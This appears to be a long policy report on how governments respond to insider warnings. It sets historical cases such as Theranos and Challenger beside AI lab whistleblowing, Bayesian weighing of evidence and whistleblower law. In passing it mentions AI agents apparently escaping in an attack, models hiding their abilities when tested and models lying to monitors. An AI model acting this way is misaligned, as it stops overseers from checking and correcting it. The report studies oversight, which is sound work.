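Berg and his colleagues were insiders in a loose sense, since they ran university laboratories and were not exposing an employer. They also had little money at stake in 1974, but Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two months before the guidelines came out. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and bills in Congress to extend them failed after many scientists lobbied against the legislation.

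The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. In July 1976 it heard Harvard biologists disagree in public about a planned laboratory and called for a halt to the riskier experiments in the city. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed the halt until the council passed its own safety ordinance the following February. That amounts to a brief, local level 6 response, which the council could obtain because the laboratories were in its city.

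### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Many of its results were unreliable, and it did much of its testing on ordinary commercial machines. Tyler Shultz, an employee whose grandfather sat on the board, complained to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2014. He also wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about proficiency testing, in which an outside body checks a laboratory's results on samples whose correct values it already knows. An official replied that the practice he described would be a form of cheating. No sanction is known to have followed that year.

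Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, complained in September 2015 to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies laboratories, about failed quality checks and the discarding of inconvenient results. Inspectors arrived that month and returned in November. In January 2016 CMS told the company that its practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In July it revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. The response rose from level 2 to level 5 in about ten months.

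Inspectors can use a complaint like Cheung's to decide where to look. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, writes that managers had kept an earlier inspector away from the room that held the company's own devices. An inspector who does not know about such a room can complete an honest inspection and find very little.

Carreyrou's reporting makes it harder to credit Cheung's warning alone. He had been questioning Theranos for months before Cheung wrote to CMS, and he published his first article in October, while the inspection was under way. Without the publicity, CMS might have moved more slowly or settled for less. The intervention was early only in the sense that the harm was scattered and no single event had revealed it. Patients had already received wrong results, and Theranos later voided or corrected tens of thousands of results.

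### What the early successes share

| Case | What others could check | Who could act | Level before any public disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reactors, 1979 | The computer calculations | The NRC | 5 |
| Bottrop pharmacy, 2016 | Expense reports and an infusion bag | Prosecutors | 2 |
| Theranos, 2015–16 | Laboratory records and test samples | CMS | 2, then 5 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Which experiments scientists planned, but not the danger | The scientists, then the NIH | 4 |
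| Challenger, 1985–86 | Damage on earlier flights | NASA | 0 |

In the first three cases, the insiders made a claim that an inspector could test in days or weeks, and the agency that heard it could enter the building or demand the records. The biologists had no such proof and said openly that they did not know how dangerous the experiments were. They succeeded because they and their colleagues were doing the experiments.

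Challenger does not fit, because the engineers had photographs and temperature records, they all agreed, and, as Boisjoly said in 1987, they "were talking to the people that had the power to stop the launch."

Two things help explain the failure. NASA both operated the shuttle and judged whether it was safe, so the officials who heard the warning would also have had to explain the delay. CMS, by contrast, did not sell blood tests. The NASA officials also reversed the usual burden of proof. NASA normally made contractors show that a flight was safe, but that evening, according to Boisjoly, it made Thiokol show that the flight was unsafe. Brian Russell, another of the engineers, told The Public's Radio that nobody could have met that standard without showing that the seals would fail. The biologists had instead asked colleagues to wait until someone had assessed the hazards.

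Governments have also acted early on a forecast that nobody could check. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought might be related to the 1918 pandemic virus. Government health experts urged mass vaccination, and President Gerald Ford announced it about seven weeks after the death. More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports linking the vaccine to a form of paralysis. The experts were advising their own government, so this was not an insider warning in the usual sense, but Kingdon's streams explain the speed well. Memories of 1918 supplied the problem, vaccine technology supplied the solution, and an election year supplied the politics. The decision also went ahead quickly in a setting where no industry stood to lose from it.

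AI employees meet only some of these conditions. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach made a claim that could be checked, but no agency had the right to inspect. Far more people signed the Pacing the Frontier letter than the eleven who signed Berg's, but most of the Pacing the Frontier signers do not decide whether a training run goes ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay of a new model comes closer to Berg's moratorium because the person who announced the delay controlled the work, but Berg's rivals also agreed to stop.

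### Why nobody knows the success rate

The many known cases of engineers whose warnings were ignored before a disaster don't show that governments usually ignore insiders. Investigators look for warnings after a disaster, and they usually find some because large organisations produce many.

If officials ignore a correct warning, a disaster may follow and make the warning famous, while a false warning they ignore is forgotten because nothing happens. If they act on a warning, no disaster follows whether it was correct or false, so the outcome doesn't show which it was.

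The historical record can look the same whether a government acts on most insider warnings or only a few, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose insiders warn of 100 real dangers and officials act in time on 90. The other ten end in disaster, and historians learn of all ten ignored warnings but only two of the 90 averted disasters. Officials then ignored the warning in 10 of the 12 known cases, or 83%, although they ignored only 10% of all the warnings. Now suppose officials act on only 20 of the 100, and historians learn of 16 of those. Officials then ignored the warning in 80 of the 96 known cases, which is also 83%.

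Studying disasters also gives a poor idea of how often warnings are correct. Officials deciding whether to act need to know how likely a disaster is, given a warning. An accident inquiry shows how likely a warning was, given a disaster, which can be close to 100% even if nearly all warnings are mistaken. Before January 1986, every shuttle had flown safely despite concerns about the O-rings, so to a manager at the time, the engineers' record looked like a series of false alarms. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way each safe flight made the O-ring damage seem more acceptable.

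Lists of successful whistleblowers, such as Beri and Baker's, have the opposite defect, since they don't show how many others made similar reports without success. The features in the table above have the same problem, because many insiders may have taken checkable claims to a capable regulator and failed without anyone writing about it.

Even a well-documented success, such as the recombinant DNA case, can be hard to judge. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, as experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than the biologists had feared. It is therefore unclear whether their precautions prevented an accident.

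The known cases show that early government action is possible and, in some of them, how it came about. Estimating a success rate would require recording every warning when it arrived and later judging whether it was correct. The NRC does something close to this. It logs safety allegations and reports how many it substantiates, though a substantiated allegation would not necessarily have led to an accident. For AI, California may produce the first partial record. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from AI companies' employees, starting in 2027.

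## Does a document persuade officials more than an expert's fear?

Nobody knows how often insider warnings are right, but officials still have to decide how much to believe them. By Bayes' rule, a warning should count for more if it is much more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it is not. Internal records are usually stronger evidence in this sense than an expert's fear, because some experts will be afraid whether or not a particular model is dangerous. Courts and investigators have also relied heavily on records, and legislators have held hearings over both records and experts' fears.

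### How far a warning should move an official

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a planned training run warrants a halt. Under Bayes' rule, the official should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the run warrants a halt, divided by the probability of seeing it if the run does not.

Suppose the odds that a run warrants a halt start at 1 to 9. If a protest letter from staff is twice as likely when a halt is warranted as when it isn't, the letter raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If an internal test report is twenty times as likely, it raises them to 20 to 9, or about 69%.

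Suppose 100 of 1,000 planned runs warrant a halt. If staff protest against 80 of those 100 and 360 of the other 900, then 80 of the 440 protests (18%) are justified. If alarming test reports appear for 80 of the same 100 runs but only 36 of the other 900, then 80 of the 116 reports (69%) are justified.

Whether an 18% chance of danger justifies a halt depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If allowing a dangerous run is three times as bad as halting a harmless one, a halt is justified when the chance of danger is above 25%, and only the test report raises it that far. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

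The test report is strong evidence only because testers rarely write such reports about harmless runs. If they raised the same alarm about half of all harmless runs, the likelihood ratio could not exceed two, and the report would be no stronger evidence than the letter. Its effect also depends on the official's starting estimate. A sceptical official who began at 1% would reach only 17% after reading the report, and would let the run go ahead.

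### Why thirteen signatures are not thirteen warnings

Thirteen people signed the right-to-warn letter of 2024, which did not ask for a halt. If it had, and if each signature were separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of two, the thirteen ratios would multiply to 8,192 and raise the official's 10% to 99.9%.

That calculation would be valid only if each person had reached the conclusion independently. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at the same company, and all thirteen endorsed the same text. People who share colleagues and reading tend to be right or wrong together, so the thirteenth signature adds much less evidence than the first. An official would also want to know how many colleagues had declined to sign.

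Independent warnings are much stronger evidence. Two of them, each with a ratio of two, would raise the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%, which is above the threshold in the example. Warnings from testers at rival companies would be nearly independent if the testers had not been in contact and had found the same failure in different models.

### What a sacrifice proves

A costly signal is a statement that is more credible because the speaker gives up something valuable to make it. The economist Michael Spence analysed the idea in 1973, using the example of job applicants who get an education partly to show employers that they are able. The signal works only if people who lack the quality would not find it worth sending.

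Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which put most of his family's wealth at risk, was such a signal. Someone who wanted money or was secretly promoting OpenAI's products would have signed. The refusal does not rule out anger at former bosses, a wish to be admired or an honest mistake.

Suppose that sincere insiders would call for a halt in 60% of cases where one was needed and in 30% of cases where it was not. A sincere warning is then twice as likely when a halt is needed as when it is not, a ratio of two. An official who suspects that the insider is insincere should use a lower ratio. A sacrifice by the insider can bring the ratio back up to two, but only evidence about the insider's judgement, such as a record of accurate predictions, or about the danger itself can raise it further.

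An insider's motive matters less when they bring records. The paralegal who copied Brown & Williamson's files had asked the company for money, but the files were genuine.

### Studies of corporate fraud

The best statistics on what insiders contribute come from research on fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with assets above $750 million between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed weak or frivolous cases, and read about 800 news items on each remaining one to find out who first exposed it.

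People or organisations outside the companies' management and boards exposed 152 of the frauds. Employees, whom the researchers count in this group, exposed 17% of these, more than any other category. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The researchers credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins. They may have undercounted employees, since an employee could have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit.

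Access to information helps explain the pattern. Inside access made a person or organisation about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, although this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the largest cases. Money also mattered. Employees exposed 41% of cases in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can claim 15–30% of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. These rewards favour insiders who have proof, because the government pays whistleblowers only when it recovers money.

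Most whistleblowers had less to gain. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost responsibilities as a result. In 45% of cases, the employee stayed anonymous. If warnings are more credible when the people giving them have something to lose, anonymous warnings deserve less trust unless records come with them.

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, looked at what happened after the government had opened a case. They combined federal enforcement actions over false accounts with 934 complaints, filed between 2002 and 2010, from employees who said their employers had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), published by Call's university, summarises the results:

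| Outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentences | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers advise caution about these estimates because a few very large penalties skew the data. They could not see whether officials had used a whistleblower's information, and serious frauds may produce both more whistleblowers and heavier penalties.

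The timing of complaints is the most useful result for judging insider warnings. In 135 of the 148 whistleblowing cases, the employee complained after the government had begun its inquiry. Some of these employees may have spoken up earlier, since the complaints were about retaliation, but most probably strengthened a case that officials had already opened, and so would fail the trigger test. Tobacco insiders similarly strengthened the FDA's case for regulating cigarettes.

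Neither study was designed to compare insiders who brought records with those who did not. Both also concern fraud, a past act that is already illegal and usually leaves false accounts behind. A forecast that a future model will escape control has no such records behind it. Fraud regulators could also demand documents without an insider's help, so an insider's documents may be worth more in AI, where officials often lack that power.

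### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

The closest recent parallel in the technology industry is Frances Haugen's 2021 disclosure. She joined Facebook in 2019 and managed products for its teams on civic misinformation and counter-espionage. After the company disbanded the misinformation team, she contacted The Wall Street Journal and gave it thousands of internal documents, which it began publishing in September 2021.

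Many of them concerned Instagram, which Facebook owned. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* quotes a 2019 presentation in which company researchers wrote: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Instagram's head had publicly described the app's effects on teenagers' mental health as "quite small".

Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023) records the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, telling her that she was "armed with documents and evidence". He compared the moment to suing the tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general and learning what their files contained. The senior Republican, Marsha Blackburn, stressed that the research was Facebook's own. That made the research hard for the company to dismiss as the work of hostile outsiders.

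Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, explained that outsiders could not have settled the matter because only Facebook could see how its system chose what each user saw. Scientists, by contrast, had been able to test the tobacco companies' claim that filtered cigarettes were safer. As with Facebook's system, outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model.

Legislators in Europe already had bills that Haugen's evidence could influence. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs* reports that her testimony would feed into a committee's work on amending it. Britain had published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, and she gave evidence to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that October. Facebook had publicised a figure of 97% for its success against hate speech, but this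 was the share of *removed* posts that its software had found before any user complained. An internal document she disclosed estimated that the company might act on as little as 3–5% of hate speech.

The committee reported in December 2021. In the Commons debate the next month, its chair cited her evidence to argue that the law should cover the systems that recommend content as well as the content itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Online Safety Bill Report Debate* (2022).

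In the United States the documents had their main effect through the courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered YouTube and Facebook's parent company, Meta, to pay $6 million over the design of their platforms. The jury relied heavily on internal records, including Haugen's and others that lawyers had obtained through litigation. A group of states had sued Meta in 2023. When four of them went to trial in August 2026, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Instagram had a "don't ask, don't tell" attitude to children under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). A week later Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child safety measures to settle with 47 states (PBS News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

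| Date | Government response | Level | Contribution of Haugen's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Senate hearing | 1 | Triggered it |
| October 2022 | EU Digital Services Act | 4 | Informed a bill already proposed |
| October 2023 | UK Online Safety Act | 4 | Informed a bill already in draft |
| August 2026 | Meta's settlement with 47 states | 4 | Probably strengthened the states' case |

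The settlement came almost five years after the first articles, slightly longer than the gap between the tobacco leak and settlement. An official who wanted to stop a training run lasting a few months could not wait that long.

### What AI insiders have disclosed

AI insiders have rarely disclosed records. The table lists their main public disclosures from 2024 to 2026 and separates what they say they saw from what they fear.

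| Kind of evidence | Disclosures | What officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | OpenAI's exit agreements, leaked to Vox in 2024 | The terms and the signatures |
| Observed incidents and practices | Saunders on security weaknesses; Kokotajlo on the Bing test in India; two OpenAI employees on poor monitoring; Coxon on unchecked code; Turner on Google's Pentagon contract | Logs, messages and contracts, if they could obtain them |
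| Expressed concern | The right-to-warn and Pacing the Frontier letters; Coxon's, Hubinger's and Turner's estimates of the risk | The speaker's position and record, but not the forecast |

The November 2026 Axios report belongs in two rows because Mills's sources both described internal tests and made predictions. One researcher, for example, predicted that much smarter models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

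The leaked agreements had the quickest effect, but they proved only what the company had asked departing staff to sign. The fullest records of a dangerous event are those of the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI and researchers it had given access, not from a whistleblower. No AI insider is publicly known to have released test records showing that an unreleased model was dangerous, so the AI cases provide no evidence of how a government would respond to such a release.

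### What a document that justified a halt would contain

A record of one alarming test would probably not be enough. Dangerous behaviour in an existing model is a reason to restrict that model (level 5), whereas a halt (level 6) would stop the training of models that do not yet exist. The document would have to connect the two, and a convincing one would probably contain:

1. **The test itself.** Officials would need complete logs, the instructions the model received, the safeguards that were switched on, and the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. An outside engineer could then repeat the test.
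2. **The false alarm rate.** This would show how often the same test flags models that later prove harmless. Without it, nobody can estimate the likelihood ratio.
3. **Failed repairs.** If engineers had tried several fixes and the behaviour had returned or grown worse in more capable versions, it would be reasonable to expect it in the next model.
4. **The plan for the next run.** This would show when training was due to start and whether the company had changed the methods that caused the problem.
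5. **The managers' response.** A message approving the run despite the results would weaken the company's argument that it could deal with the problem itself.

Even a document with all of this might justify stopping only one company's training run. Halting the whole industry would require similar results from at least one other developer, or good reason to think that every developer's training methods had the same flaw.

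### When no conclusive document exists

Waiting for such a document could be a mistake, because the first loss of control over a very capable model would have no earlier case to test against. If a model recognised a test and hid its abilities, the report would be falsely reassuring. More capable models would be better able to do this, so a clean report is weaker evidence for them.

For this reason, people who fear an irreversible catastrophe want officials to act on less evidence. The Bayesian calculation can allow for this with a lower threshold for halting a run. If allowing a dangerous run is 19 times as bad as halting a harmless one, the threshold falls from 25% to 5%, and the official who began at 10% should halt the run before receiving any warning. But the same reasoning would stop every run that carried a 10% risk, and critics can fairly object that its conclusion comes almost entirely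 from estimates of probability and harm that experts widely dispute.

Documents can also mislead. The Facebook slide about "one in three teen girls" seems to refer to all teenage girls, but it was based on a narrower finding from a March 2020 presentation, that 32% of teen girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. The finding also relied on the girls' own accounts, which cannot establish how much harm Instagram caused. Facebook said the newspaper had misread the research, and its head of safety told senators it was "not a bombshell". Blackburn answered that she had seen studies the company had not shared with the public, and she thought Facebook was the one misrepresenting them. Outsiders did not have all the evidence, so each side could accuse the other of using it selectively.

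AI test records would be even easier to misread. Researchers try to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes with safeguards turned off, and some train models to deceive in order to study deception. A leaked transcript of a model lying to its monitors could come from such an experiment. To find out whether it did, an official would need the surrounding records or someone who had worked on the test.

Officials can fail to act even on good, complete evidence. Harry Markopolos, the analyst who recognized Bernard Madoff's fund as a fraud, said he gave the SEC everything he knew in May 2000 and reported his concerns five times. Call and colleagues cite his case as a warning that regulators can overlook credible whistleblowers. His evidence was financial analysis, which the SEC had staff to check. Few government agencies have staff who could check the logs of an unreleased model.

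## Whom can a lab employee tell, and what protects them?

An official usually needs records, or a person who can explain them, to check an insider's claim. An AI company employee who can provide either might go to the company itself, a regulator, a legislator, an outside safety organisation or the press. US law protects some of these disclosures but gives almost no protection to an employee who talks to an outside safety organisation, even though people there are often better able than officials to judge a claim about an unreleased model.

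### The five channels

| Channel | Who hears | How fast they can act | Risk to the employee | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline or manager | Managers, sometimes the board | Within hours, if they agree | Moderate, since managers may work out who complained | Usually nothing |
| Regulator | Officials who keep the source's name secret | Weeks to months | Low if the law covers the report | Little, unless the regulator acts |
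| Legislator | Members and their staff | Days for a letter, much longer for a subpoena | Moderate, because protection depends on the employer | Often a good deal |
| Outside safety organisation | Specialists who can read test logs | Days to give advice, but they cannot compel anything | High | Whatever the company lets them publish |
| Press | Everyone | Days | High unless the source stays anonymous | The most, but seldom with records |

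The company itself can act fastest on a warning because it can stop a test the same day. OpenAI has an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But Reuters reports that some employees who complained about the company's security came away from talks with leaders and the board believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. They had warned, for example, that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work. The attack probably did more to cause this than nearly four years of complaints.

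No US agency licenses or inspects frontier training, so an employee who wants to warn a regulator has to find one with authority over part of the problem. The SEC can act if a company misled investors, and the FTC can act if it misled consumers. The SEC's role may soon grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would then protect their staff who report fraud against shareholders, which could include lies about safety.

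Legislators can publicly ask a company technical questions, though they cannot order it to stop. On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful while revealing less of its thinking. Eight days later Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI about "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", terms for designs that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The article probably prompted at least some of the questions, though OpenAI had itself acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor. The letter was a level 1 response.

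From January the Democrats will be able to back such questions with subpoenas, and committees are likely to invite tips from employees. An order President Trump signed on 20 November complicates this for federal contractors, including several AI developers. They must tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and withhold whatever the White House considers privileged. The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) points out that the order leaves employees' own right to talk to Congress intact, but that managers may be unsure how to react when they learn that someone has done so.

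Outside safety organisations have no legal power, but their findings can reach people who do. In August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) challenged OpenAI partly over an incident that Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, had identified.

The press puts the most pressure on a company. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that public objections from staff work because companies fear losing talented people, and that events will often move too fast for legislation. OpenAI backed down over its non-disparagement agreements within a week of the first article, which supports his argument, but that dispute was about contracts, and nobody has shown that an article can stop a training run.

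### Dangers that break no law

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids. Congress has written exceptions for whistleblowers one industry at a time, and most of them cover reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face attack. If an employee had foreseen that the agents might escape and had told a government body, it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected that employee, because the risk that a model might escape is not itself illegal. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only those made by government employees. New York law protects private employees who report such dangers. Many frontier researchers work in California, where the general whistleblower law covers only reports of legal violations.

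Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The law does not protect an engineer who hands over the design of a model that is dangerous but legal.

Employees of companies with government contracts may have a way around this. Two federal statutes protect contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain people, including members of Congress. The National Law Review notes that employees cannot sign these rights away. An employee who faces retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, may later go to court, and can win reinstatement, back pay and legal fees. On the wording alone, an engineer at an AI company with a Pentagon contract could tell a senator about a dangerous model. But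 the statutes exclude the intelligence agencies, and a court might require the danger to be related to the contract. No court is known to have applied them to a frontier model.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 was the first US law with whistleblower rules written for frontier developers, and it covers reports of dangers as well as violations. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

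The rules on proof may matter as much as the rules on who is covered. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

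The coverage is narrow, however. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, would probably not have qualified. The Act also doesn't mention contractors.

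Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anyone may report an incident to the Office, so an employee could alert it when the company has not. But the Act does not list the Office as a protected recipient, so the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which applies only if the company has broken a rule.

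Congress could also weaken SB 53. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft includes its own whistleblower protections, and it is unclear whether California's employment rules would remain in force alongside them.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects former staff, contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. Once they show that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report. A report that meets the directive's conditions does not count as a breach of a confidentiality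 agreement or of trade secret law.

The EU's whistleblower directive, like most US whistleblower law, covers only reports of legal breaches, but a dangerous model is more likely to involve a breach in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who thinks a company has ignored a serious danger can report a breach of that duty. A US employee with the same concern would have no federal safety duty to cite.

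The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can submit documents anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can ask them questions without learning who they are. A researcher in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

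Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some of its staff have a protection that most of their American colleagues lack.

### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give employees across the United States similar protection. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have never required a catastrophe to meet the "substantial and specific danger" standard,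 which makes it much easier to satisfy than SB 53's threshold.

Under the bill, an employee would need only a reasonable belief, could report inside the company or to the government, and could not be forced into private arbitration. Employees who faced retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives a six-year limit for filing a claim and says there would be no financial rewards for reporting. It lists independent contractors among those covered, but Sayidali and colleagues describe contractors as an addition in a later version. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

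According to Sen. Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee supporting the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. It did not pass. The Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November, and Congress had not enacted it by early December. If it does not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its passage would be a level 3 response.

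### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. In 2025, before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on why AI systems should keep writing out their reasoning where people can monitor it. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from several AI companies.

That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets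 before sharing it. Meanwhile, Korbak was working with METR on its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

After The Information published its article about Astra, OpenAI began looking for the source. Investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later the company called all three researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

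OpenAI says an investigation "found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It has said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told The Wall Street Journal that staff were not allowed to use Signal for this, though that was not the only reason for the dismissals. Its research leaders say they agree that the industry should keep its models monitorable.

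The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak said the company accused him of using "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later said the access itself was not a problem, so its reason for firing her is the hardest to identify. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

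Both sides agree that the three had argued for monitorability inside the company, that some of them communicated with Greenblatt on Signal, and that Korbak's job included working with METR. The public does not know what sensitive information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

On 8 October the researchers warned OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in a published letter that the company's messages about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak later said that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, since the rules on what staff may tell an outside assessor are evidently so unclear that a member of the official liaison team lost his job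 over them.

In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions, according to Constantin, including what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted a reply by 13 November, but none is publicly known. thezvi reports that all three researchers saw the company's November agreements with outside assessors as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise, and argued that the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

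### Would any law have covered them?

Whistleblower law protects people for what they disclose. The researchers say in their defence that they disclosed nothing confidential, so their best legal argument concerns what they said inside OpenAI.

If Balesni and Korbak worked in California, SB 53 could apply to them. Balesni had raised his concern with a senior executive, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Both worked on detecting dangerous behaviour, so they could probably show that they were covered employees. They would have more trouble showing a specific and substantial danger, because part of their concern was about designs that OpenAI might adopt later. If they succeeded, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information. The deletion of the messages could hurt both sides, because neither could use them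 to show what the researchers had told Greenblatt.

SB 53 would not protect the conversations with Greenblatt, because it protects only reports to authorities and to people inside the company, and Redwood Research and METR are private organisations. The federal bill would not protect reports to a nonprofit either, though its lower threshold for danger would make the researchers' internal complaints easier to defend. The 2024 right-to-warn letter had called on companies to fill this gap by giving staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation.

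There is a fair argument for leaving this gap open, because an employee could otherwise call any friendly group a safety organisation and give it designs worth billions of dollars. Legislators could deal with this by approving particular organisations and binding them to secrecy. The people best able to understand a complaint about opaque reasoning could then hear it lawfully.

### Confidential systems that work at scale

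Other industries have had confidential reporting for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a formal allegation programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA operates for the FAA, collects accounts of mistakes and near misses. The SEC pays for tips that lead to large penalties.

| | NRC allegation programme | NASA's aviation system | SEC award programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Several hundred allegations in a typical year | Roughly 100,000 reports a year | About 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year |
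| What happens to a report | NRC staff check it, often through inspectors based at the plant | Analysts look for hazards and alert the FAA and industry | Enforcement staff decide whether to investigate |
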